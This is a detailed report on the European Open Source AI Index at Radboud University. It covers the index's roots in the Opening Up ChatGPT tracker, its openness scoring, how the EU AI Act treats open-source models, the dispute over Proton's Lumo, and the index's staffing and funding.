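# The European Open Source AI Index: from a university tracker to a public website

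## The two published surveys behind the index, and the launch of the website

The European Open Source AI Index is a free public website and database that rates the openness of generative AI models, which produce text, images, code or sound on request. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, founded it and announced it on 24 February 2025. For each model, the index's contributors record what the maker has released and kept back, and where readers can check. The index grew out of an earlier tracker, an online table called Opening Up ChatGPT, which the Radboud researchers launched in July 2023. Two conference papers, from 2023 and 2024, explain how the models are judged.

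### What there is to open

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the often billions of numbers that it learns in training. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, the training data. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Further training on instructions and good answers, often with human ratings of the model's replies, turns it into the end model that people use. Developers call this second round instruction tuning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it uses human ratings. Many small teams skip the first round and tune another developer's base model, so whatever that developer kept secret stays secret in the models built on it.

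For ordinary software, the meaning of "open source" was close to settled. If programmers publish their source code under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the definition since 1998, anyone may inspect the code, change it and pass it on. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) describes that definition as binary, meaning that software either meets it or does not.

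A model has no obvious equivalent of source code. In the post that announced the index, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) asked what the source of Llama, Meta's family of language models, would be. It could be the training code or the training data, without which the code produces nothing useful. The weights let a user run the model, but nobody can work out from them what went into it. Even with all three, repeating the training would take computing power that only a few large companies can afford. The OSI has since written a definition of open source AI, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) summarises as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* recounts that critics object to the definition mainly because it does not require open data.

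This leaves room for open-washing, which means calling a model open or open source while withholding most of what would let others inspect or rebuild it. The product is usually an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but the developer publishes little else. Some cases are cruder, such as Lumo, an assistant that the privacy company Proton advertised as "fully open source" without making clear which language models it ran on (Dingemanse, 2025).

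Accusations of open-washing can be made too freely. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members knew what was missing from "open" releases, argued about it at length, and still made good use of the models. The study calls for a more precise definition of open-washing. That seems fair, although people who debate licence terms on a forum are unusually well informed, unlike a school that picks a chatbot because it is labelled "open".

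In Europe the label also has legal value. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The consultancy BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that such providers, if based outside the EU, need not appoint an authorised representative there. These exemptions don't apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The conditions don't require providers to release training data, so an open-weight model under a suitable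 licence can qualify even if its provider discloses nothing about that data beyond the summary required of every provider. The exemption survived the July 2026 amendments to the Act, and it matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August the Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

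### The 2023 survey and the tracker

The starting point for *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) was OpenAI's decision to withdraw access to Codex, an older model, at three days' notice, three months after it launched ChatGPT. Liesenfeld and colleagues counted at least 100 research papers whose reproducibility this undermined. They wanted to know what researchers could use instead, which features mattered in judging the alternatives, and how to keep track of a field that was changing by the month.

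They searched academic search engines and code repositories for text generators that had a similar design to ChatGPT and aimed to be open. They left out Google's Bard because it was too closed, and Microsoft's Bing because it only put a front end on OpenAI's model. Small and unfinished projects were eligible if they had an open licence and enough documentation. As of June 2023, they had found 15 projects, and they rated each one as open, partial or closed on 13 features.

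The survey found that most projects were open in some respects and closed in others. All 15 were significantly more open than ChatGPT, and most shared source code, but at most half shared the data from the RLHF step, which does much to make a model feel like a chatbot. Many had inherited undocumented web-scraped data from their base models, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. The two most open projects were one built on BLOOMZ, from the BigScience research collaboration, and Open Assistant, which had crowdsourced its own tuning data. The survey also found licensing conflicts. The makers of Falcon invited commercial use of their models but had tuned them with Baize, a dataset released strictly for research.

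Fifteen projects is a small sample, and Liesenfeld and colleagues presented the paper as a snapshot, with the tracker to continue after it. In a press release that summer, *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, Radboud University described the paper as mainly "a call for action" and pointed readers to the live website. The team kept the judgements shown on the site as text files in a public repository. Anyone could edit a file or write a new one and submit it for review, and the table updated whenever the files changed.

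### The 2024 survey

A year later, in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) repeated the survey on a larger scale and with the AI Act in mind. They looked for systems whose makers marketed them as "open source", this time including text-to-image models, and relied only on what the makers had published.

The paper's survey covers 46 systems, of which 40 are text generators and 6 are text-to-image generators. The results also include ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as closed reference points, which are not part of the count. The paper's abstract says "over 45". Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI* gives 45 in one paragraph and "over 45" in another, while *How Open Are Open Models?*, a newsletter summary, gives 40 plus six.

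The number of openness dimensions rose from 13 to 14 with the addition of the model card, a standard fact sheet about a model. For text generators they are:

| Group | Dimension | What earns a full mark |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Source code | All code for data processing and training is open to inspection |
| | Base model data | All training datasets are open to inspection |
| | Base model weights | Weights are public and the training procedure is open |
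| | Instruction-tuning data | All tuning datasets are open to inspection |
| | End model weights | Final weights are fully open |
| Documentation | Code | Every component has thorough documentation |
| | Architecture | Design and training setup are fully described |
| | Preprint | An archived paper covers all parts of the system |
| | Peer-reviewed paper | A reviewed paper covers data, training and tuning |
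| | Model card | Comprehensive on architecture, training, tuning and evaluation |
| | Data sheet | Comprehensive on how the makers collected and curated the data |
| Access and licensing | Package | A versioned software release is in a public package index |
| | API (a connection for other programs) | Access is unrestricted |
| | Licence | An OSI-approved or "responsible AI" licence covers the whole system |

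Most image generators have no instruction-tuning step, so the authors replaced the two tuning dimensions with watermarking and prompt moderation for these models. Both are scored on disclosure, so a maker that states plainly that its images carry no watermark gets full marks for watermarking.

The licence row does not show that the rule for the top mark changed. In 2023 only a true open-source licence earned it. By 2024 a responsible AI licence, which forbids certain harmful uses, earned it as well, although the OSI's definition requires that use be allowed for any purpose. Licensing was grouped under documentation in 2023 and with access in the 2024 paper, while the tracker's table put it under availability. The grouping does not affect a model's total, because every dimension has the same weight.

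Each open dimension scores 1 point, each partial one 0.5 and each closed one 0. In the tracker's last table, BLOOMZ has 11 open, 2 partial and 1 closed, which gives 11 + (2 × 0.5) = 12.0 out of 14. OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, ranks first with 12.5, from 12 open, 1 partial and 1 closed. It scores 0 for a peer-reviewed paper and 0.5 for its API.

BLOOMZ's two partial marks, for end model weights and licence, are a bit puzzling. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's text describes those weights as openly available, and BLOOMZ's code and weights carry the two kinds of licence that earn credit under their criteria. A literal reading of the criteria would seem to give BLOOMZ 13.0 and put it ahead of OLMo. The notes behind those cells may explain the marks, but a half-point lead at the top of this table still does not mean much.

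Equal weighting matters more. In the same table, Mistral 7B-Instruct scores 5.5 with both data dimensions closed, while Falcon-40B-instruct scores 4.5 despite partly disclosing both kinds of data. The models would tie if the two data dimensions counted double, and Falcon would lead if they counted triple. The authors chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency, but they acknowledge that other weightings are possible and suggest heavier weights for users who need to know what went into a model.

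These quibbles change little in the overall picture. OLMo, BLOOMZ and AmberChat (from a project called LLM360) came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else, and models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. In the tracker's last table, Llama 2 Chat has 3.0 points, from six partial marks and no full ones, and ChatGPT has 0.5. Meta had introduced Llama 2 as "open source" and described its training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out as open.

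The survey links this to what it calls release by blogpost, in which a company announces a model with a claim of openness and a table of flattering test results, and no scientific paper follows. It also argues that companies withhold data to avoid legal and scientific scrutiny. The survey is good evidence of what companies withheld but much weaker evidence of why, since nobody asked them, and companies protecting commercial secrets would leave the same cells empty.

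Training data is the least reliable part of the measurements, as the authors admit. They write that even the most open makers in the survey described their data instead of sharing it directly. A full mark in that column may therefore mean less than the definition suggests.

### Why "composite" and "gradient"

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call openness composite because it consists of separate elements that a maker can release or withhold one by one, and gradient because each element, and therefore the whole, can be more or less open. In the launch post, they compare it to press freedom, which researchers assess by combining legal, political and social measures, and contrast it with temperature, which a single instrument can measure.

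The practical argument against a single test of openness is that companies can game it. The 2024 paper shows that almost half of the text generators look open when judged by their weights alone, but only a handful do when judged by instruction tuning. If a regulator settles on one test, companies will lobby for the one they find easiest to pass, and releasing unreadable weights under an open licence is very easy. The authors made the same case in a discussion on the OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, where they questioned whether any binary definition is wise.

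A law has to be binary at some point, because a provider either owes the documentation or does not. The paper describes how a regulator could set a cutoff on the score or sort models into bands like the EU's energy labels. Legislators instead based the exemption in force on a licence and a short list of published items, which is close to what the paper had warned against.

Both papers are now out of date, but their method is still useful. The 2024 paper defines every dimension in an appendix, links each judgement to public evidence and keeps the data in a versioned repository, so readers can redo any judgement themselves. It does not show how open models are today. Its legal discussion quotes a February 2024 draft of the AI Act, and its account of Llama stops at Llama 3. In the tracker's last table, Llama 3 scores 2.5 and Llama 3.1, a later addition, scores 4.0.

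### From table to website

By the end, the tracker held more than 50 models, each with 14 judgements, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld replaced it mainly, they said, because it had become hard to read. "Not everyone likes looking at enormous tables", they wrote in the launch post, and people often wanted advice on a model for teaching, a comparison of two particular models, or a list of all models with both source code and scientific documentation. The new site offered written guides, text search, filters and side-by-side comparison, and it covered code, video and audio models as well as text and image models. It kept the tracker's basic idea for scoring. The launch post mentions 15 features, while the European Open Source AI Index elsewhere describes 14 dimensions, and the post does not name the extra one.

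The researchers left the old table online with a notice saying that the index had replaced it, that they no longer updated it, and that they had tripled the number of models.

The dates in these records differ slightly. Radboud University's *How open is generative AI?*, a news item from 2025, states that the index "was launched in 2023", but that is when the tracker launched. The index under its present name dates from February 2025. In a closing note on the tracker's repository, Liesenfeld and colleagues describe the project as "active 2022-2024", perhaps counting preparatory work, though elsewhere they give July 2023 as its launch date. 24 February 2025 is strictly the date of the index's announcement, since the site's news page lists two earlier articles, one on DeepSeek from 25 January and one on the German model Luminous from 17 February.

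## What the database and its public files show about coverage and updating

### Which models get in

According to the readme of the European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, contributors should include any instruction-tuned generative system that its provider describes or markets as "open" or "open source". They judge how open it is afterwards. The index therefore includes models that are falsely described as open, which makes sense for a project about open-washing, and leaves out models whose providers make no such claim. ChatGPT, which the tracker kept as a closed reference point, is no longer in the list.

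The maintainers relax this rule slightly in the description they wrote for an archived copy of the European Open Source AI Index in May 2025. They also include models, such as DeepHermes, whose makers are so clearly part of the open-source scene that the claim is implicit. They find candidates through user suggestions, a chatbot leaderboard, the model library of Ollama (a program for running models on one's own computer) and the most-liked models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models. Once a model is in the index, they watch for later releases from its maker.

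One entry normally covers a whole model family. Contributors judge the largest model in the newest version. According to the readme, this can hide differences between sizes and changes over time.

According to a guide by Blankvoort (2025), a Radboud student who works on the index, the team also usually skips models whose main contribution is the dataset used to fine-tune them, and models ported to different hardware or a different architecture. It skips near-copies such as Flan-T5, an improved version of Google's T5. It also skips merged models, which combine two existing ones, because developers have mostly used merging to climb leaderboards.

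The list does not follow these rules strictly. Blankvoort's example of dataset fine-tuning is Airoboros, but Airoboros was in the list two weeks after his guide came out and was still there in August 2026. He also names AMD's models trained on AMD hardware as a case for exclusion, yet AMD's Instella has an entry. Llama has five entries, for versions 2, 3, 3.1, 3.3 and 4, despite the newest-version rule. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has an entry although it is older than instruction tuning. There may be good reasons for each of these, but a reader can't conclude much from a model's absence.

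Blankvoort (2025), in *Assessing the Representativeness of the OSAI Index*, compared the index with the team's own log of models from Ollama, the leaderboard and Hugging Face's 100 most-liked. Only 28.24% of the model families in the log were in the index. The entries came from 13 countries. Compared with Hugging Face, image models looked underrepresented and audio and video models overrepresented, and Meta had slightly more than its share because of its many Llama models. Blankvoort acknowledged a backlog and did not know how well the index covered Europe.

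He still concluded that the index was a "fairly representative sample" of open-source AI, which seems generous. The log comes mostly from popularity lists, so comparing the index with it can't reveal much about obscure projects, and the team then picks the models it considers most relevant. The index is better described as a useful catalogue of well-known models that claim to be open. It isn't suited to estimating what share of all "open" models withhold their data.

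### Model types and performance classes

The site sorts models into five types: text, image, code, video and audio. In a guide to the types, Blankvoort and Dingemanse explain that chat models and instruction-tuned models both go under text. Code models are either general language models with extra training on code, which can discuss a program with the user, or models trained only on code, which mainly complete it. The text list also contains two speech recognition systems, Whisper and Omnilingual ASR, presumably because they produce text. A model can appear under more than one type, so adding up the five lists would count some models twice.

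Since April 2025 each model also has a performance class, which Kalra (2025), in *Introducing Performance Classes in the OS AI Index*, presented as a way to find a suitable model without following every new benchmark:

| Class | Which models belong in it |
|---|---|
| Latest | A small, hand-picked set of top performers |
| Full | Strong general-purpose models that don't necessarily lead |
| Limited | Small models for niche tasks, and older ones that newer designs have overtaken |

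The classes are separate from the openness judgements. Kalra writes that the team consulted a range of popular benchmarks to choose the top class, but she gives no thresholds, so an outsider could not reproduce the sorting. The top class also has to be updated constantly. In a December 2025 version of the European Open Source AI Index site, the *Stable Diffusion* entry still listed a model from October 2024 under "Latest".

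### Counting the entries

If the researchers had tripled the tracker's 50-odd models by early 2025, as they announced, the index then held at least 150. The figure for the tracker probably includes image generators, because the tracker's last text table has only 45 models besides ChatGPT. For text models, dated snapshots of the site allow a direct count:

| Date of the list | Text entries |
|---|---|
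| Tracker's last table | 45 |
| 25 June 2025 | 96 |
| 23 July 2025 | 99 |
| 9 April 2026 | 123 |
| 27 August 2026 | 123 |

The July figure probably covers all the text models in the European Open Source AI Index, although the front page that month introduced the list as "some popular text models" and pointed to the full index for more. The list contains all 96 models from the index's snapshot of four weeks earlier plus three additions, and several of the listed models, such as minChatGPT, are hardly popular.

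Neither the front page nor the database page gives totals for the other four types. If "tripled" was meant literally, and the text list was about as long in early 2025 as in June, a rough guess is that the other types had 50 or 60 entries in total.

Updating the index between July 2025 and August 2026 took more work than the net gain of 24 text entries suggests. All 24 were new families, and no family disappeared, but successors with different names replaced six existing entries. For example, Kimi K2.5 replaced Kimi K2, and DeepSeek V3.2 replaced V3. At least nine other entries kept their name while the underlying model changed, as when OLMo moved from version 2 to version 3. In total, there were at least 39 models to assess, which required at least 546 separate judgements.

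Replacing a model can greatly change an entry's rank. Poro, a Finnish model, ranked fourth in July 2025. Its makers built the next version on Llama, and by August 2026 Poro ranked 25th. Mistral's main entry went from 42nd of 99 to 96th of 123 when Mistral Large 3 replaced an older model. The live site doesn't show these changes, so it can't show whether makers are becoming more or less open.

The maintainers deposit releases of the database in Zenodo, a public archive for research data, so that researchers can cite and reuse a fixed version. One release records the index as it stood on 12 May 2025, and the archive listed two releases by late August that year. Each release contains the data files, so anyone could use them to count the image, code, video and audio models, or to compare every judgement on a model at two dates. Two releases are too few to show much change over time, but GitHub,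 the code-hosting site where the live files are kept, also stores the changes made in between.

The description of the May release has a stray "not" in its definition of the top mark for training data. Read literally, the definition gives a maker full marks if none of its data sources are open. The readme has the correct wording.

### How an entry comes about

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a model. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Contribution Guidelines*, the process works like this:

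1. A contributor checks that the model is not already in the index and opens an issue, a public note on GitHub asking for it.
2. The same person or somebody else writes a file for the model in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read.
3. For each openness dimension, the contributor enters a judgement of open, partial or closed, with a link to the evidence. A note giving the reasoning is optional.
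4. The contributor submits the file as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the database.
5. The maintainers review it, ask for changes if necessary, and merge it into the database, which settles the issue.

The website takes its entries from the database. Guides and news posts are in a separate repository, so the foot of each page shows two dates, one for the data and one for the other content.

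The European Open Source AI Index's *CodeUp.yaml* file rates CodeUp, a code model that a PhD student built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The file described here comes from a fork, someone's own copy of the repository, so the official version may differ. The file marks the base model's training data as closed and notes that Meta has not disclosed it anywhere. The tuning data counts as open, with links to three public datasets. The base weights count as partially open because users must request access from Meta. CodeUp has 1 open, 9 partial and 4 closed judgements, which would give 5.5 points out of 14 by the tracker's method.

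Some of those judgements look wrong. The file marks CodeUp's own weights as partial, but the only note is that they are available on Hugging Face, which should earn a full mark under the readme's definition. The evidence for CodeUp's architecture is a paper on Llama 2, and the evidence for its model card is the card of another Meta model, Code Llama 70B. The links in the file make such mistakes easy to find.

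This file may also explain why the launch post mentions 15 features when the readme has 14. Under the API dimension, the file includes an extra judgement on the meta prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before the user types anything. Counting that separately would bring the total to 15, but the researchers don't confirm in the post or the readme that they did so.

Two of the rules have changed since the 2024 survey, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable. First, a "responsible AI" licence no longer earns the top mark. The readme now requires OSI-approved licences for the whole project, including the data and training code. Second, the index has dropped the survey's special dimensions for image generators. When a model has no separate base and end versions, contributors now enter the same information in both fields. In Stable Diffusion's entry, the base and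 end fields for data have identical notes, as do those for weights, so a simple sum would count data and weights twice.

It is unclear whether the site still uses a simple sum. Visitors can download the scores from the database page of the European Open Source AI Index, but the page gives no formula. Its filter panel lists 12 of the dimensions and omits package and API, so those two may no longer count.

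The order of the list suggests that the site still adds up points, as the tracker did. In August 2026, 12 neighbouring models, from XVERSE down to BitNet, were in exact reverse alphabetical order, and so were 10 others, from Vicuna to AquilaChat. The models in each group almost certainly had equal scores, and the site then sorted them by name. Adding up points would be expected to produce many such ties, though they don't prove that all dimensions have equal weight. XVERSE's place 11 ranks above BitNet is therefore no evidence that it is more open.

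### How much of the work the community does

In July 2025 the index's front page called it "community-driven". Statistics from its GitHub repository, Language Technology Assessment's *Main database of generative AI systems* (2024), give little support to that description. By the end of August 2025, nine accounts had opened 40 issues, of which 27 had been closed after an average of 51 days. The maintainers had merged seven of nine pull requests.

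The breakdown by author in the same statistics adds up to 50 issues and 13 pull requests, so one set of figures must be incomplete or out of date. In the breakdown, five accounts that match names on the index's team page opened 41 of the 50 issues, and three of those five submitted every pull request. Four other accounts opened the remaining nine issues. Either set of figures shows that outsiders had made suggestions but none had submitted an entry.

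Even the team seems to have used the official procedure only some of the time. The statistics show 326 pushes (direct uploads of changes to the repository), compared with those seven merged pull requests. Some pushes may have been automatic, but the gap is very large.

These figures are more than a year old, and the project may have attracted more help since. An undated copy of Language Technology Assessment's GitHub overview page lists the database with 19 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and five forks, compared with 11 and two in August 2025. That suggests more interest, but not necessarily more contributors. In the Zenodo description, the maintainers write that responsibility lies mainly with their centre at Radboud and that they hope to decentralise the work eventually. That description is more accurate than "community-driven", because the index is a staff project that outsiders are welcome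 to join.

### How current the site is

The index's team page also describes its data as "continuously updated", but on 26 November 2026 the site still showed data from 27 August. No text models had been added to the list since 9 April, and the models on it were still the same versions.

The index's team was evidently still rechecking old entries. Between April and August, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 53rd to 74th place and CT-LLM from 14th to 29th, too far to be explained by a reordering of tied models. The base model listed for Apriel, from the software company ServiceNow, changed from one of ServiceNow's own to Mistral's Pixtral-12B. But a visitor in November would probably not have found a model released since the spring.

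The written content is older still. The latest news post in the August version of the site was from 2 December 2025. In it, Liesenfeld criticised Mistral for withholding the training data of Mistral 3, which was released that day. The newest guide in the European Open Source AI Index's *All guides* in January 2026 was from 29 December 2025 and is the first of a planned series of five.

Old posts can also mislead because their embedded model data changes with the database while their text does not. In August 2025 Dingemanse called OLMo the "current leading openness champion". His post now displays data from August 2026, when OLMo ranked fourth, behind YuLan, Apertus and BLOOMZ.

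### The dispute over Lumo

That post was about Lumo, Proton's assistant. On 29 August 2025 Dingemanse announced that Lumo was the least open "open" assistant the team had ever added. It qualified because Proton called it open source, but he found nothing open about it. The argument that followed tested the index's entry rules.

Proton's Lumo account replied on the social network Bluesky that Lumo "isn't a model". The account said that Lumo used open models, including the one Dingemanse had just praised as the most open, and that users could find the models' names in the privacy policy. The policy listed Nemo, OpenHands 32B, OLMo 2 32B and Mistral Small 3.

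Dingemanse answered in an update on 1 September. The only open code he could find was for Lumo's mobile and web apps, and he compared this to calling Windows open source because Microsoft has published the code of its terminal program. Proton had not released Lumo's system prompt or explained how Lumo chooses a model for each question, so users never know which model they are getting. He argued that Lumo could be at most as open as the least open model behind it. He would not change the assessment without technical documentation, but he invited Proton to submit a pull request. He also allowed that Lumo might not be unified enough as a system to belong in the index.

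Dingemanse is right that open apps don't make an assistant open, and the readme does cover a "system or model", so a product that chooses between models can qualify. But most of the dimensions assume a single model. Whether Lumo's base model data is open, for example, depends on the model, since one is OLMo and two others come from Mistral. The researchers also have a precedent for leaving Lumo out. They excluded Microsoft's Bing from the 2023 survey as a mere front end, although Bing, unlike Lumo, had not claimed to be open.

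A separate category for assistants, with judgements on the system prompt, the routing and the models used, might solve this. For now, the entry shows how little Proton had disclosed about the system as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the models Lumo uses. In the August 2026 list, a year after the exchange, Lumo was still last, and its base model was listed as "Undisclosed" even though Proton had named four models.

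## Who hosts, staffs and pays for the index

### The home at Radboud University

In July 2025, the front page of the European Open Source AI Index listed Radboud University's Centre of Language and Speech Technology as host and, in the footer, the Centre for Language Studies as a supporter. It did not explain how the two are related. The address of Radboud's web page about the index places the Centre of Language and Speech Technology under the Centre for Language Studies, which suggests that the host is part of the supporter. Both founders work at the Centre for Language Studies.

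A GitHub account under a third name, Language Technology Assessment, owns the database and the website's files. Its owners describe themselves as a research group at Radboud that studies interactive interfaces and generative AI, with the index as their "current focus". The account showed no public members in January 2026. Liesenfeld lists technology assessment as one of his research areas, so the group is probably the index team under another name.

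The index is European mainly in its location. Its makers call it "EU-based", and they collect information on EU regulation as well as on openness. Neither they nor Radboud University names an EU body as host or funder, and the scores have no legal force under the AI Act. The index also covers models from outside Europe, though Radboud wrongly described it in a 2025 news item as an overview of AI projects "in Europe". YuLan, the top text model in August 2026, is Chinese, and Meta, a US company, has several entries.

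### The team

In November 2025, the team page of the European Open Source AI Index named six people. Liesenfeld, an assistant professor, studies the social and regulatory effects of language technology and develops open-source software for language processing with the Netherlands eScience Center. Dingemanse is a linguist. The page still listed him as an associate professor, but according to Radboud University's *Mark Dingemanse appointed Professor of AI*, he has held a chair in the Faculty of Arts since 1 September 2025.

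Dick Blankvoort, a student intern on the index, seems to have done a lot of the daily work. By the end of August 2025 he had opened 18 of the database's issues, twice as many as either founder, according to the *main-database* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of public software. He and Dingemanse wrote at least four of the site's guides, and Blankvoort wrote the newest.

He may since have left Radboud. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists his affiliation as the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and doesn't mention Radboud, though he could be working for both.

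The team page had no biography of Nityaa Kalra, but she introduced the performance classes and, in July 2025, wrote a news post with Dingemanse about an openness index for music models. The page listed Adem Kaya and Ada Lopez by name only. Lopez is presumably the co-author of the 2023 survey. The page didn't give anyone's working hours or contracts, so readers can't tell who was paid for work on the index and who volunteered.

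### The money

In the site's footer, the team credits the Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the national research funder of the Netherlands, as supporters. The credit was there in July 2025 and still there on 27 August 2026, below Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's launch post. It is good evidence of formal backing, but it does not show whether the centre provides money, staff time or only server space, or which NWO grant the team meant.

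The index has one confirmed NWO grant, an Impact Explorer 2025 grant, which Radboud University announced by mid-October 2025 in a news item that also reported a nomination for the Huibregtsen Prize. NWO uses this scheme to help researchers explore whether an unexpected finding could be useful to society. *NWO Impact Explorer 2025*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam research institute ILLC, describes the grant as a small top-up for ongoing projects in NWO's existing programmes, which researchers carry out with an "impact partner".

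Dingemanse and Liesenfeld are using the grant to develop open-source tools for critical AI literacy. They aim to teach school pupils and students how AI models work and how to question them, and to give policymakers information that helps them audit AI in healthcare, education and government. Radboud's description of the plan doesn't mention assessing new models or keeping old entries current, which is the work the database most needs.

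Radboud does not state the size of the index's award. According to the University of Amsterdam's *NWO funding for Marjet Brolsma and Floris Roelofsen* (2025), the scheme pays between €20,000 and €30,000 per proposal. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *NWO Impact Explorer grant for Romit Chowdhury (ESSB) and Hub Zwart (ESPhil)* gives the same range, so the index's award almost certainly falls within it. An award of that size would probably pay for less than a year of one researcher's time.

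The index was one of at least five projects that won grants in the 2025 call, so the award was less exclusive than it may look. University of Humanistic Studies' *NWO funding for Multivoiced Archive project* describes the archive as one of four winners, and the index may have been another. But Radboud University's *Impact Explorer Grants for research into a toolkit for maternity care* reports three awards besides those to the index and the archive, so four can't be the final total.

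Radboud doesn't give the grant's dates either. The archive project was due to run from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, according to the University of Humanistic Studies' *The Multivoiced Archive*. If the index's grant had a similar term, it has already ended, and the team hasn't said what will replace it. The database's last known update was on 27 August 2026, four days before the archive project was due to end, but this is probably a coincidence because the index's grant was for teaching and policy tools.

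Dingemanse also holds a much larger NWO grant, which is easy to mistake for funding for the index. According to Radboud University's *Vici grant for Mark Dingemanse (CLS)*, he received €1.5 million, at least 50 times the most that an Impact Explorer grant can pay. It funds a five-year research programme, Futures of Language, on three subjects:

- human language as a kind of technology, which the researchers study by comparing social interaction in different languages
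- the ideas about language that developers build into products such as Alexa and ChatGPT
- the way people talk about such products, for example by saying that a chatbot "apologized"

The money is for postdoctoral researchers, PhD candidates, computing power and software engineers. Radboud's announcement doesn't mention the index. The index's team page gives the programme's dates as 2024–2029, but the announcement of Dingemanse's chair gives 2025–2030. One range may start with the award and the other with the start of the work.

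The Vici grant and the index are probably connected. The Impact Explorer adds to existing projects, so Dingemanse and Liesenfeld presumably linked their application to one, and the Vici programme is the obvious candidate. The Multivoiced Archive and one of the Amsterdam awards both build on Vici projects. The NWO credit was also in the site's footer months before Radboud announced the smaller grant, so it may refer to the Vici grant. But neither Radboud nor the index's team has documented any Vici money or staff going to the index.

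The running costs and the cost of the website have not been disclosed. The website's footer credits it to a designer called BSTN and has a copyright date of 2024, before the Impact Explorer grant. According to Ecosyste.ms, the database repository had no file on funding, governance or future plans at the end of August 2025.

Upkeep may not be expensive, though. The text list needed at least 39 assessments between July 2025 and August 2026. At one working day each, these would take one person about eight weeks, not counting work on other model types or rechecking old entries. If that is roughly right, the index mainly needs time from people whom Radboud already employs or teaches. It could then survive without a new grant, but it would suffer if one or two of them left.

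### The partners

The July 2025 front page of the European Open Source AI Index listed five research groups but did not describe their roles in the index. Radboud's grant announcement names a sixth partner, the National Education Lab AI (NOLAI), and describes a role for one of the five, iHub.

| Partner | Evidence of the tie |
|---|---|
| NOLAI | Works on the AI literacy tools under the Impact Explorer grant |
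| iHub, Radboud's research hub on digitalisation and society | Works on the same tools; also on the front page |
| AI Accountability Lab, Dublin | On the front page; Blankvoort's affiliation in the 2026 paper |
| Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), Karlsruhe | On the front page only |
| AI Policy Lab, Umeå University | On the front page only |
| NRW AI Lab, run by KI.NRW and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany | On the front page only |

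The groups in Karlsruhe, Umeå and North Rhine-Westphalia may have advised the team, exchanged staff or simply agreed to be listed. The Dublin lab is the only partner outside Radboud with a published product that links it to the index.

### The Dublin paper on training-data summaries

That product is the 2026 paper by Blankvoort and colleagues, which assesses the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires. The European Commission's AI Office published a six-page template for these summaries in July 2025, but did not explain how to judge the quality of a completed summary. Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit, also at the Dublin lab, developed a method for doing so. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, funded the work, and its employee Maximilian Gahntz supervised it. The paper is therefore evidence of shared people and data, but not of a formal joint project with Radboud.

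Blankvoort and Pandit broke the template down into 242 small checks, such as whether a provider has given its name or whether it has given contact details. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0, like a judgement in the tracker, but they then weight the scores because some information matters more. Checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and checks for accessibility and comprehension towards a usefulness score. Blankvoort and Pandit leave out questions that don't apply to a model but count optional ones as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who answer them.

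They first looked for summaries to test from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then used the index as a directory to identify more models and providers, but did not use its scores. By January 2026 they had four summaries, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but lacked the official title. They don't specify how many of these five documents they found through the index.

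The last column of this table, which is not from the paper, gives each model's place among the index's 123 text entries in August 2026.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 2nd |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash, Poland) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 85th |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | Not a text model |
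| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 5th |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 47th |

Apertus did very well on both measures, but the two can differ widely, as they do for Phi-4 and Bielik. Phi-4 ranks 38 places above Bielik in the index, which also gives credit for weights, code and papers, but Phi-4's data document was sparse and had sections missing. When asked about public training data, Microsoft answered that it follows the relevant laws on personal information, which the authors found neither relevant nor clear.

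Bielik's makers, by contrast, wrote a decent summary for a model they had built on one of Mistral's. Mistral had published no summary of its own, so readers of Bielik's summary might still not know what data went into the base model. A provider can earn a good grade in this study by filling in the form well, even if nobody can inspect the data.

The grades are less precise than the percentages suggest. The authors chose the weights and did not test the method with the artists, rights holders or regulators the summaries are meant for. They recorded no disagreements about the scores, but one author scored each summary and the other then checked the result, which makes disagreement less likely than separate scoring would. Bria also scored high partly because it uses only licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little information.

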